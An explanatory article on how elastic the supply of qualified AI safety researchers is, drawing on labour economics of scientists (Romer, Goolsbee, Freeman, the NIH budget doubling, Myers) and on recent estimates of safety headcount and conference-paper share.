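# The elasticity of the supply of qualified AI safety researchers

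## What does it mean for the supply of AI safety researchers to be elastic?

AI safety researchers include technical researchers, who study how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as intended and how to detect when they do not, and governance researchers, who study how laws and institutions should handle the risks. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work. The elasticity of the supply of researchers is how much the number of people able to do the work changes when something else changes, such as their pay, the field's total funding, or the size of the machine learning profession, from which many of them come.

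In practice, the question is how many more capable researchers additional money would produce. If spending on AI safety doubled, the number of capable researchers might also double, or it might rise by only a quarter, with the rest of the money going into higher salaries, or it might hardly change, at least for some years. A funder who expects the first outcome can pay for more posts, while a funder who expects the last would do better to find out what is limiting the number of researchers and spend on that. Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate for this field, so any answer has to come from partial evidence, and different pieces of evidence often measure different things.

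### Three elasticities

An elasticity is one percentage change divided by another. The supply elasticity of researchers uses pay:

supply elasticity = % change in the number of qualified researchers ÷ % change in their pay

If a 10 per cent rise in pay increases the number of qualified researchers by 5 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,050, the elasticity of supply is 0.5. Economists call supply inelastic when this figure is below one and elastic when it is above one. At zero, pay has no effect on the number of researchers.

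The funding elasticity uses total spending on the field in place of pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, showed why the two differ. Spending on research staff is the number of staff multiplied by their average wage, E = N × w, so spending can rise without adding any researchers. Romer was writing about American subsidies for research and development. One per cent of US output was then about $100 billion a year. At $200,000 to hire and equip each worker, that sum would pay for roughly 500,000 more people, and he asked where they would come from. A single firm with a new grant can always hire someone, but if the total number of scientists is fixed, it can only hire them away from other firms, and the new money ends up as higher wages for existing scientists.

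Romer's identity also gives a rough answer to the question about doubling. If all the money goes on pay and the supply elasticity, ε, stays constant, a small percentage rise in spending is the sum of the percentage rises in staff and pay, so the funding elasticity is ε ÷ (1 + ε).

| Supply elasticity | Funding elasticity | Change in researchers if spending doubles | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
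| 0 | 0 | none | +100% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | +26% | +59% |
| 1 | 0.5 | +41% | +41% |
| 3 | 0.75 | +68% | +19% |
| unlimited | 1 | +100% | none |

Even a supply elasticity of three, which most economists would consider high, leaves the field with well under twice as many researchers. The real relationship between funding and headcount is looser than the one in the table. Some money can go to computing time, which safety research also needs, without changing pay or headcount. Money can also fund training, which enlarges the pool of candidates at any given wage and could push the funding elasticity above one. Romer was considering every scientist and engineer in a country, whereas AI safety is a small field next to a very large one, so it can in principle recruit from outside without raising wages much, provided that the skills carry over.

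Research on other technical professions does not settle which row of the table to expect. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) described the labour supply of research workers as "quite inelastic", while Ryoo and Rosen's *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004) found decisions to enter engineering "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects.

The machine learning elasticity is the percentage change in the number of safety researchers for a one per cent change in the size of the machine learning workforce. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 machine learning specialists, or 1 per cent, work on safety, and the workforce doubles. With an elasticity of one, the number of safety researchers also doubles, to 2,000, and their share stays at 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number rises to about 1,400 and the share falls to 0.7 per cent. With an elasticity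 of 1.5, the number rises to about 2,800 and the share rises to 1.4 per cent. The number of safety researchers can therefore grow even as their share of the workforce falls. Whether that is a problem depends on how much safety work each additional piece of capabilities work (work whose main aim is to make AI systems more able) creates.

### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Macmillan's introductory economics textbook distinguishes two ways an occupation can gain workers. Higher pay attracts people from other jobs, which is a movement along the supply curve on a graph of pay against number of workers. When more people are willing to do the job at the same pay, the whole curve shifts. According to the textbook, causes of such a shift include changes in population and immigration, in the pleasantness, safety or status of the job, and in wages in other occupations that use the same skills.

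Supply elasticity measures only movement along the supply curve, which is the change in headcount caused by a change in salaries. This matters in AI safety because many people enter the field out of concern about AI, and a rise in that concern would bring in recruits even if salaries stayed the same. An observer who saw salaries and headcount rise together might attribute all of the growth in headcount to salaries.

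Growth in machine learning pushes the supply curve in both directions. It produces more people with the right skills, which adds to the potential supply of safety researchers, but it also tends to come with higher pay for capabilities work, which makes safety jobs relatively less attractive. The machine learning elasticity is the net effect, so the number of graduates alone isn't enough to calculate it.

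### How long the response takes

The same pay increase can have almost no effect on the supply of workers within one year and a large effect within five. An appendix to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes what happens after a sudden jump in demand for engineers, such as the one caused by the founding of NASA in 1958. At first, employers can hire only a few extra people, who put off retirement or come back early from leave, so the supply curve is nearly vertical and wages jump. The high wages draw students into engineering degrees, and they graduate about four years later. Wages then fall, employers who had complained of a shortage see a glut, and enrolment drops again. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. An elasticity measured in the first year would be close to zero, while one based on the number of engineers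 in the fourth year would overstate the lasting effect.

The cycle is weaker if students expect the glut, because they will be slower to enrol, and if employers can hire people who need no lengthy training. Immigration has supplied such people in American engineering, and the National Academy of Engineering describes it as a short cut that flattens the long-run supply curve. Experienced machine learning researchers could have the same effect in AI safety if they can switch with little retraining.

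The usefulness of the long-run elasticity depends on how soon the research has to be done. In a spring 2026 hiring notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving said that many employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable models) increasingly expect AI research and development to be fully automated within a year or two. If they are right, researchers who need five years of preparation will arrive after the period when the funder most wants them. If automation takes longer, the long-run elasticity is more useful than the short-run one.

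A related source of confusion is the difference between the stock of researchers and the yearly inflow. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter on the job market for doctoral scientists and engineers, sets out the accounting that Ryoo and Rosen used in their model:

researchers this year = researchers last year − leavers + new entrants

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and in one year 100 leave and 200 join, which brings the total to 1,100. If extra funding raises the number of entrants to 300, the total is 1,200 instead. The inflow has risen by 50 per cent, but the stock is only 9 per cent larger than it would have been. If a tenth of researchers left every year and the number of entrants stayed constant, the stock would eventually settle at 3,000 with the extra funding and 2,000 without it. That difference is also 50 per cent, but it would take many years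 to reach.

Published figures often measure inflows of new workers. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, for instance, reports that the number of petroleum engineering graduates from American universities quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, after hiring and starting salaries jumped. But an older generation of petroleum engineers was retiring at the time, so the total workforce may have grown much more slowly.

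### Who counts as qualified

How elastic the supply is depends on what "qualified" means. In the strict sense, a qualified researcher is someone whom an AI safety employer would hire to do research with little supervision. People who have finished some training but still need close guidance are a level below, and a much larger number who would like to enter the field are below them. Research leads, who can set a direction and supervise others, are at the top.

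Applicants are plentiful. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of posts and documents about hiring in the field, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, a figure based on its author's then unpublished research. Some people presumably apply to several programmes, so the number of applications overstates the number of individuals. The review also projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will complete such programmes in 2026. Supply looks very responsive when measured by the number of applicants or newly trained juniors.

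MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described many talented juniors but a shortage of people able to supervise them, even at organisations with the money to hire. These were impressions from a small sample, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws the same contrast between junior and senior researchers from a wider set of documents. A single elasticity for all researchers would therefore average over large differences, since more funding could produce a large rise in applicants, a moderate rise in trained juniors and, for some years, almost no rise in research leads.

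Employers can also change their hiring standards. The National Academies chapter points out that in a shortage they may accept less able or less qualified staff, in which case headcount responds to money more than the amount of good research does. The organisations that MATS interviewed had instead become extremely selective, because they could not spare anyone to train a weak hire. But some told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

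### Who employs them

Safety researchers work mainly at frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at nonprofits, in university groups, and at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some work at for-profit safety companies or independently on grants. Employers do not all want the same people. In a May 2024 report, MATS found that safety teams at frontier labs most wanted "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an established line of research, whereas technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff had more need of "amplifiers", who manage and support other people's research.

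Nonprofits and frontier labs also get their money from different sources. A foundation grant may double a nonprofit's budget without affecting a frontier lab's safety team. According to MATS, engineers already on staff at the labs do most of the work of building safety measures into products, so a lab can enlarge that group by reassigning people, without any change in the outside supply. MATS also came across larger organisations that had the capacity to grow but could not because internal rules limited their headcount. The number of people employed at such an organisation is a poor measure of how many qualified people would have taken a job there.

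### Why growth rates do not give the answer

Dividing the growth in researchers over some period by the growth in funding gives a funding elasticity only if the funding caused the growth in researchers. If funding doubled while the number of researchers rose by 80 per cent, the ratio is 0.8, whether or not the funding caused the rise.

A larger supply of researchers can also cause spending to rise. Coefficient Giving's notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, said that the funder expected to direct about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from its main donor. It also said that the funder lacked good applications for many projects it wanted to support, and that money would go unspent because there were too few staff to assess grants. Under those conditions, spending rises because more good researchers and founders have work to fund. The notice was a job advertisement, so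 Coefficient Giving had reason to stress the staff shortage. One commenter objected that he could name five organisations able to make good use of an extra $10 million, and a reply from Coefficient Giving acknowledged that worthwhile groups sometimes have funding gaps while they wait for a review. On either account, spending in a given year depends partly on how many proposals the funder could find and assess.

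Public alarm may also raise both numbers. The notice opens with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and then mentions the tens of billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to spend. Such news can lead a donor to give and a machine learning engineer to change jobs in the same month, even if the donor's money has no influence on the engineer.

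*Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* (Angrist and Krueger, 2001) describes how P. G. Wright dealt with a version of this problem in 1928, when he tried to estimate the elasticities of supply and demand for flaxseed, the source of linseed oil. Each observed price and quantity is a point where a supply curve crosses a demand curve. When both curves move over time, a line through the points follows neither. Wright therefore looked for things that moved only one curve. Weather changed the supply by changing the yield per acre, which let him trace demand. The price of cottonseed, a substitute, changed the demand for flaxseed, which let him trace supply and estimate an average supply elasticity of 2.4.

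The equivalent for AI safety would be funding that rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the people available to hire. A donor's unexpected windfall might qualify. But if the windfall came from shares in AI companies, it would probably arrive during a boom that was also drawing more students into machine learning, and the ratio would count some of those students as a response to the donor's money. The boom would also raise the salaries that capabilities teams could offer, which would draw researchers away and make the money look less effective than it was. The raw ratio could therefore be too high or too low, and the growth figures alone cannot show which.

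## What do economists know about how scientists respond to money?

Most of the evidence comes from American physics, engineering and biomedicine. The federal government pays for much of the research in those fields and has sometimes changed its spending abruptly, which lets economists see how salaries, enrolments and research topics respond.

### How a budget divides between pay and people

Let S be total spending on researchers' pay, w their average pay and L their number, so that S = wL. Write the supply curve as L = A·w^ε, where ε is the supply elasticity and A stands for everything besides pay that affects how many people are willing and able to do the work. Substituting the second equation into the first gives S = A·w^(1+ε). Solving for pay, and then for the number of researchers, gives:

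w = (S/A)^(1/(1+ε))

L = A^(1/(1+ε)) × S^(ε/(1+ε))

If A stays constant, headcount grows as S^(ε/(1+ε)) and pay grows as S^(1/(1+ε)), so the funding elasticity of headcount is ε/(1+ε). When ε is 0.5, doubling the budget raises headcount by 26 per cent and pay by 59 per cent. When ε is 2, it raises headcount by 59 per cent and pay by 26 per cent.

The same equations give the cost of adding one more researcher, which is (1 + 1/ε) times the average salary. If the average salary is $200,000 and the elasticity is 0.5, an extra researcher costs $600,000. The new recruit receives $200,000, and the other $400,000 goes to raises for everyone already in the field. With an elasticity of 2, the cost falls to $300,000.

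Suppose the budget stays the same but A doubles, so that twice as many people are willing to do the work at any given salary. With an elasticity of 0.5, headcount rises by 59 per cent and average pay falls by 37 per cent. So when supply is inelastic, doubling the number of willing and able people adds more researchers than doubling the budget does.

All of this assumes that pay adjusts until the number of jobs matches the number of people who want them. Some employers instead keep salaries fixed and choose from a queue of applicants. As long as the queue contains people good enough to hire, these employers can spend all of a budget increase on new posts, and the funding elasticity is close to one whatever the value of ε.

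### How much of the money went into salaries

Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* compared changes in federal research spending with scientific workers' wages in the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government household survey. The clearest episode is the defence build-up of the early 1980s. According to the estimates Romer reports, federal research spending rose 11 per cent relative to the size of the economy between 1980 and 1984, which raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent.

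If total spending on each profession's pay had also risen by 11 per cent, the formula above would imply a supply elasticity of about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. This conversion is rough. Defence money was probably concentrated on these two professions, which would mean that their total pay rose by more than 11 per cent and the true elasticities were higher. But private employers also hire physicists, and if their spending grew more slowly, the true elasticities were lower.

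Goolsbee argued that, because of these wage rises, the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Those estimates measure research by how much employers spend on it, and when a subsidy raises wages, spending goes up even if nobody does any more research. Firms that receive no federal money also have to pay more for the same scientists, so they do less research, which offsets part of the increase from federal funding.

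These are short-run results, and newer work on the long run is more encouraging. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified all the significant changes in the research budgets of five major federal agencies since the Second World War. They found that increases in non-defence research funding led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run. That result would be hard to explain if higher salaries had absorbed all the money. But it isn't an estimate of labour supply, since better equipment could also have contributed.

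### Whether students follow the money

In the long run, higher pay can attract more students into science. Romer doubted that American universities would let this happen, partly because students knew little about what scientists earned. He had a research assistant request information from the top ten graduate departments in each of six scientific and technical fields. None of the 60 departments supplied figures on graduates' salaries, even after a second request, whereas seven of ten leading business schools included them in the first packet they sent.

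He also thought that universities had reasons to hold science enrolments down. A university with many permanent staff in the humanities can't easily move them into physics when students' interests change, and its departments resist shrinking relative to the others. It can keep the balance by making science degrees harder to finish. Among white students, 12 per cent entered university intending to study natural sciences and 9 per cent engineering, but only 8 per cent and 5 per cent of graduates took degrees in those subjects. In comparable second-level courses at 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of mathematics students received an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent of English students.

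Neither fact proves that universities were restricting supply, since some students would have left science under any grading system. Romer's comparison with foreign students is stronger evidence. American universities expanded their doctoral programmes in science and engineering after 1986, and the number of doctorates they awarded each year rose from about 12,500 to about 19,000 by 1995. The number going to US citizens rose from roughly 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to foreigners doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000. The extra places therefore did attract more people, but much of the increase came from outside the American undergraduate system.

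Romer concluded that the government should pay for training directly instead of relying on subsidies to employers. He proposed grants to universities that raise the share of their undergraduates who take science and engineering degrees, and a new, much better funded kind of fellowship for graduate students. He also wanted standard exams in these subjects, because employers had few objective ways to compare graduates of different universities. In the equations above, these measures would increase A.

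Freeman and Salzman are more optimistic about students and universities in *Engineering in a Global Economy*, their introduction to a collection of studies of the engineering job market. Their most striking example is petroleum engineering, where starting salaries rose in the early 2000s and the number of graduates began to boom within two or three years. Two of the largest departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, limited their own expansion because they feared that jobs would later collapse, but other universities took the extra students. Freeman and Salzman also note that about a third of new American engineering graduates take jobs outside engineering because they find other careers more attractive. Better pay could presumably draw some of them back.

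The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Romer was asking about the total number of scientists and engineers in the country. A student who chooses petroleum engineering over mechanical engineering increases the number of petroleum engineers but not the total number of engineers. The supply of workers to a small specialty can therefore be very elastic even if the supply to the whole profession is not. The petroleum figures also come from a field that people could enter with only an undergraduate degree.

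### Training delays and the cobweb cycle

Richard Freeman, the same economist who later wrote with Salzman, set out the cobweb model in 1971, with engineering as the main example. In its simplest form, students enrol according to current pay, and employers can absorb a larger graduating class only at lower pay. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in pay increases the next class by ε per cent, and that a 1 per cent fall in pay lets employers hire η per cent more people. Then:

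pay gap for the next class = −(ε/η) × pay gap for this class

The pay gap is the percentage difference between current pay and its long-run level. If ε is 0.5, η is 1 and a surge in demand pushes pay 20 per cent above its long-run level, the next class will graduate into pay 10 per cent below that level and the one after that into pay 5 per cent above it, so the swings die out. If ε is larger than η, the swings grow, so the more strongly students react to current pay, the less stable the market becomes.

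Real swings should be milder than this. The model treats each graduating class as the whole workforce, but most engineers have been working for years. It also assumes that students predict their future salaries from today's, whereas Ryoo and Rosen's findings fit better with students who think ahead.

A sudden change in funding can cause a similar cycle even if students make no forecasting errors. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences*, explain this in terms of the stock of working scientists. In a field of 10,000 scientists where 5 per cent leave each year, 500 recruits a year keep the total steady. If a funder wants 15,000 scientists within five years, the field needs between 1,500 and 1,700 recruits a year. Once it reaches the target, it needs only 750 a year, so openings for newcomers fall by more than half.

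Spreading the same growth over 20 years avoids most of this drop and may also be less disruptive. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that doubling the speed of growth more than doubles the annual disruption from work such as setting up laboratories and training staff. If each year's disruption rises with the square of the number of scientists added that year, growth over 20 years causes a quarter of the total disruption that the same growth over five years does. This is an argument for gradual increases, but it leaves out the benefit of having the research done sooner.

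### What happened when the NIH budget doubled

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, went through a cycle of this kind. Its annual budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 76 per cent increase after consumer price inflation. Growth then almost stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6 per cent less in real terms than in 2004.

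The number of researchers rose much less than the money did. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, the number of postdocs (researchers with a recent doctorate who work in someone else's laboratory) grew by 18 per cent in the biological sciences, and the number of full-time senior academics in the life sciences grew by 13 per cent. They also report that the number of standard NIH research grants grew by 19 per cent, from about 6,270 awards in 1998 to 7,450 in 2003. Much of the extra money must have gone on other things, such as larger grants.

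Higher prices seem to explain only a small part of the gap. Freeman and Van Reenen also report that the budget rose by 66 per cent after adjustment for the prices that biomedical laboratories pay, which means that laboratory costs had risen by about 6 per cent more than consumer prices. If the NIH had been the only employer and the supply elasticity had been 0.5, the formula would have predicted a 46 per cent rise in real pay. The comparison is loose, because laboratory costs include equipment and supplies and other organisations also employ biologists, but it suggests that most of the increase did not go into higher pay. Recruitment from abroad may be one reason, since much of the growth in postdocs came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the United States.

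Most of those new postdocs could not expect to run their own laboratories. Their numbers grew rapidly, but the number of principal investigators, who lead laboratories and hold the main grants, barely changed. About three-quarters of postdocs got academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent to do so in the 2000s.

Grants became much harder to win after 2003. Applications kept rising while the number of awards fell, as these figures for standard grants show.

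| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from scientists seeking a first grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Applications from previous grant holders | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |

By 2006 both groups were receiving fewer awards than in 1998, before the doubling began. Applications rose partly because individual scientists sent in more proposals in response to lower success rates, so the number of applications was a poor guide to the number of scientists.

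It is also unclear how much extra science the doubling produced. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the money, or whether the papers got better. They recommend steadier growth, temporary funding to help laboratories through cuts, and a preference for younger researchers when proposals are equally good, because they have more years to use what they learn.

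### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

A field can also grow by attracting established scientists from other topics, without waiting for new graduates. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money this takes in biomedicine. Scientists propose their own topics for most NIH grants, but the agency also invites applications on particular subjects. Each of these calls set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours, according to an earlier post, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019).

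Myers scored the similarity between each call and each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare topics. There were about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, according to the article's online appendix, and about 5 in 10,000 led to an application. He then estimated how the chance of applying depended on this similarity, the money available and the number of competitors a scientist could expect. Large sums attract more competitors, so an analysis that ignored competition would understate how strongly scientists respond to money. Comparing the effect of similarity with the effect of money shows how much funding scientists require to move a given distance from their past work.

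It took a large amount of money to get scientists to change topic. Myers's lecture slides on the published article, *The Economics of Science* (2023), put the elasticity at about 0.1, which means that 10 per cent more expected funding leads a scientist to change topic by about 1 per cent on the similarity scale. In the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers wrote that a change of one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. He left that figure out of the published abstract, where he wrote only that a small change of topic requires substantial funding.

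Myers also compared the targeted calls with ordinary grants. If scientists could switch topics without difficulty, they would keep applying to the targeted calls until the expected award was no higher than for ordinary grants. Instead, the targeted awards were larger and applicants were more likely to win them. The difference in expected award measures how much extra money it takes to get scientists to switch. He found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants appeared to be more productive, possibly by enough to offset the extra cost.

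This elasticity of 0.1 measures how far scientists move, whereas the supply elasticity measures how many people do the work. A topic could attract plenty of scientists for little money if many were already working close to it. Almost everyone who responded was already working on something similar. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose past work was most similar to a call had roughly 100 times as large an effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

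The evidence is less clear on whether scientists stay with a new topic after the grant ends. In the 2019 post, Myers wrote that the change faded after four to five years, but in his 2023 slides he described it as persistent.

### What carries over to AI safety

Competition from rival employers is a problem in AI safety too. Safety organisations compete for staff with companies that do capabilities work, and if both raise salaries in response to a shortage, part of any new safety funding will go to people who would have worked in the field anyway. Long training also limits supply, mainly of research leads. A funder can pay for a large intake of fellows in one year, but it can't quickly produce people experienced enough to supervise them. In biomedicine, the number of postdocs grew rapidly while the number of principal investigators hardly changed, and a brief surge in safety funding could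 have the same result.

Many junior safety jobs do not require a doctorate. Someone who already knows machine learning may need months of preparation, rather than the four to eight years Romer gave for a doctorate, so any cobweb cycle should be weaker. Changing topic may also be cheaper than in Myers's study. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, while a machine learning researcher who moves into safety can often keep using the same kinds of models, code and computers.

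The small size of the field could make an even larger difference. Romer's argument that new money only raises wages applies when the total number of scientists is fixed and the subsidy covers all of them. Suppose that the number of machine learning specialists is fixed but that safety employs only a share s of them. If a 1 per cent rise in pay leads other employers to cut their machine learning staff by η per cent, and all of those people move to safety, then:

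supply elasticity for safety = η × (1 − s)/s

If 1,000 of 100,000 specialists work on safety and η equals 1, the elasticity is 99, so the field could double in size with hardly any increase in pay. This assumes that every specialist is equally able and willing to move, which Myers's results give good reason to doubt. If only 3,000 people, including the 1,000 already in safety, have suitable skills and interests, the elasticity falls to 2, and doubling the budget would raise headcount by 59 per cent. The number of people with suitable skills and interests therefore matters much more than the size of the machine learning profession.

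Moral concern about AI increases A but may lower ε, since people who would do the work anyway do not need a raise to join. If they are also willing to wait for a post at existing salaries, funders can hire from this queue without raising pay. The very low acceptance rates of research fellowships show that a queue exists for junior places, but many people in it would not count as qualified researchers in the strict sense. For research leads, whom employers struggle to find even when they have the money, the pay-and-headcount formula with a low elasticity is probably a better guide.

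## How many safety researchers are there, and have they kept pace with machine learning?

About 1,100 people were working on AI safety in 2025, according to McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. Around 600 of them did technical research, and around 500 did non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 he estimated about 300 and 100, respectively. All figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one.

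On these figures, technical staff doubled in three years. The number of papers at the main machine learning and language conferences grew by a factor of 2.3 over the same period, so safety research seems to have fallen slightly behind. But the share of those papers on safety was about 13 times as high in 2025 as in 2020, which suggests safety research grew much faster than the rest of machine learning. The two measures differ mainly because they count different people and use different definitions of safety.

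### Where the headcount comes from

McAleese listed the safety organisations he found through web searches and an AI research tool. He estimated how many people at each one worked on safety, using team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses. His technical list has 70 organisations, three of which have closed, and the other 67 had 604 FTEs in 2025. An earlier edition gave a total of 620 and listed Apart Research, a nonprofit, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. The corrected table lists it once, with 30.

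These are his 2025 estimates for AI companies and government bodies:

| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Meta | 5 | not listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | not listed | 10 |
| European AI Office | not listed | 50 |

McAleese counted 90 technical FTEs at the four companies, or 15 per cent of the total. That count is probably too low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese included only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and he acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

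Some teams have grown much faster than the field as a whole. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, said that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year and that FAR AI, a nonprofit, was doubling each year, as MATS had done throughout its history. Kidd was arguing that strong applicants can always find work, so he had reason to choose fast-growing teams. Even rapid growth in one team adds little to the total. A team that went from 20 people to 60 would add less than 7 per cent to a field of 604, and nothing if it hired the extra 40 from other safety organisations.

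### How fast the headcount has grown

The number of technical FTEs rose from 300 to 600 in three years, which is growth of 26 per cent a year. McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to yearly estimates from 2010 to 2025 and got 21 per cent a year.

One reason for the difference is that the curve covers a longer period, including the 2010s, when the field grew slowly. Another is that McAleese gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded, which inflates the early numbers and makes later growth look slower. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010, its founding year. A commenter who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing this kind of work, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

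The 2025 list is more thorough than the 2022 list, which creates a different problem for comparing those years. His 2022 post listed 20 technical organisations, but the corrected 2025 table has 39 entries with founding dates of 2022 or earlier, so some of the apparent growth comes from groups he missed in 2022. On the other hand, the 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, and the 2025 table has no such category.

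The two lists put rough limits on the growth rate. Applying the method of constant sizes to the corrected table gives 386 technical FTEs in 2022. Growth from 386 to 604 is 16 per cent a year, which is probably too low because the method treats every organisation as having stayed the same size since 2022. If instead the 2022 list was complete, the listed organisations grew from about 220 FTEs (excluding the 80 others) to 604, or 40 per cent a year. This is probably too high, because the 2022 list was missing many groups. The 26 per cent from the two headline totals lies between these limits. If growth continued at 16 to 40 per cent a year, there would be roughly 700 to 850 technical FTEs by autumn 2026.

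The model in the 2022 post forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The later count of 604 was 25 per cent higher. Growth may have been faster than forecast, but the later count also covered more organisations, which could explain the whole difference.

For non-technical work, a rise from 100 to 500 is growth of 71 per cent a year, while McAleese gave a fitted rate of about 30 per cent. He fitted a straight line here, which means that the percentage growth rate falls over time, so the 30 per cent can only be an average.

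The 71 per cent figure is hard to believe. Of the 489 FTEs in the published non-technical table, organisations founded by 2022 account for 294, almost three times his 2022 total for all non-technical work. Part of the increase comes from more generous counting. He put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge, at about four people in 2022 and 25 in 2025. Someone who works there commented that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI, which would make the 2025 figure about six. The centre's growth would then be 14 per cent a year rather than 84 per cent.

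Google Scholar profiles provide some independent evidence that governance research has grown quickly. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed "AI governance" as an interest, and by 2025 there were more than 300. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and some of those listed in 2025 may have been studying the same questions under another label in 2022.

### Who the count leaves out

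A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, objected that the post counts people at AI safety organisations and so misses the many academics who work on safety in groups that don't describe themselves that way. He expected these omissions to outweigh any overcounting of staff who do other things. He also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical table has only one group at a Chinese university, with 10 FTEs. He estimated 18 for his own centre, which the table puts at 10.

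Another commenter noticed that revisions to past years always went up. The new estimate for 2016 was over 100 technical researchers, up from below 50 in the 2022 post. If this happens because people enter the dataset years after they start working on safety, the current count may also be too low. The commenter suggested that the true number could be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would be about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that the revisions came partly from adding organisations and partly from a change of method, since the 2022 model had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its current size. Revisions caused by the change of method are not evidence that he is missing people now, so the commenter's correction is probably too large.

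Some people in the count would not be qualified researchers in the strict sense. The technical table includes 20 FTEs at MATS and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes, where many staff presumably train or support researchers instead of doing research. It also includes a student group at Harvard.

The non-technical total is an even less accurate count of researchers. McAleese classed 161 of the 489 FTEs as research, 223 as governance and 79 as advocacy, with the rest in forecasting and smaller categories. The governance category includes the Centre for the Governance of AI, which does a lot of research, but also the European AI Office, which is a regulator. There are therefore probably well under 500 governance researchers.

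### Safety's share of machine learning papers

Counting conference papers is a way to measure safety research without relying on a list of organisations. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences: four on machine learning, three on natural language processing and three on AI ethics. Silva wanted to test whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and concluded that it does not. The paper also gives yearly figures for safety papers. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are combined here because they were calculated by subtracting the other years from the total.

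| Year | All accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A language model read the title and abstract of every paper and sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. It classed borderline papers as safety or ethics. A related model then rechecked the selected papers and removed those in which safety was only a side issue. This left 2,182 of the 3,172 papers initially classed as safety.

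The classification is imperfect, but its errors are unlikely to explain the trend. A language model from another developer agreed with the original model in 85 per cent of cases on whether safety was more than a side issue in a paper. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most papers passed this test. Where the two models disagreed, a human author sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. The number of papers selected by the initial screen, before any were removed, also rose steeply.

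The definition of safety could have a larger effect. Silva counts research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. This includes attacks on chatbots but classes attacks on narrow image classifiers as reliability research. A group that tested image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore enter the safety count, even if its skills and methods had hardly changed. Machine learning moved towards large language models during these years, so some of the growth in safety papers probably comes from existing researchers switching to these models.

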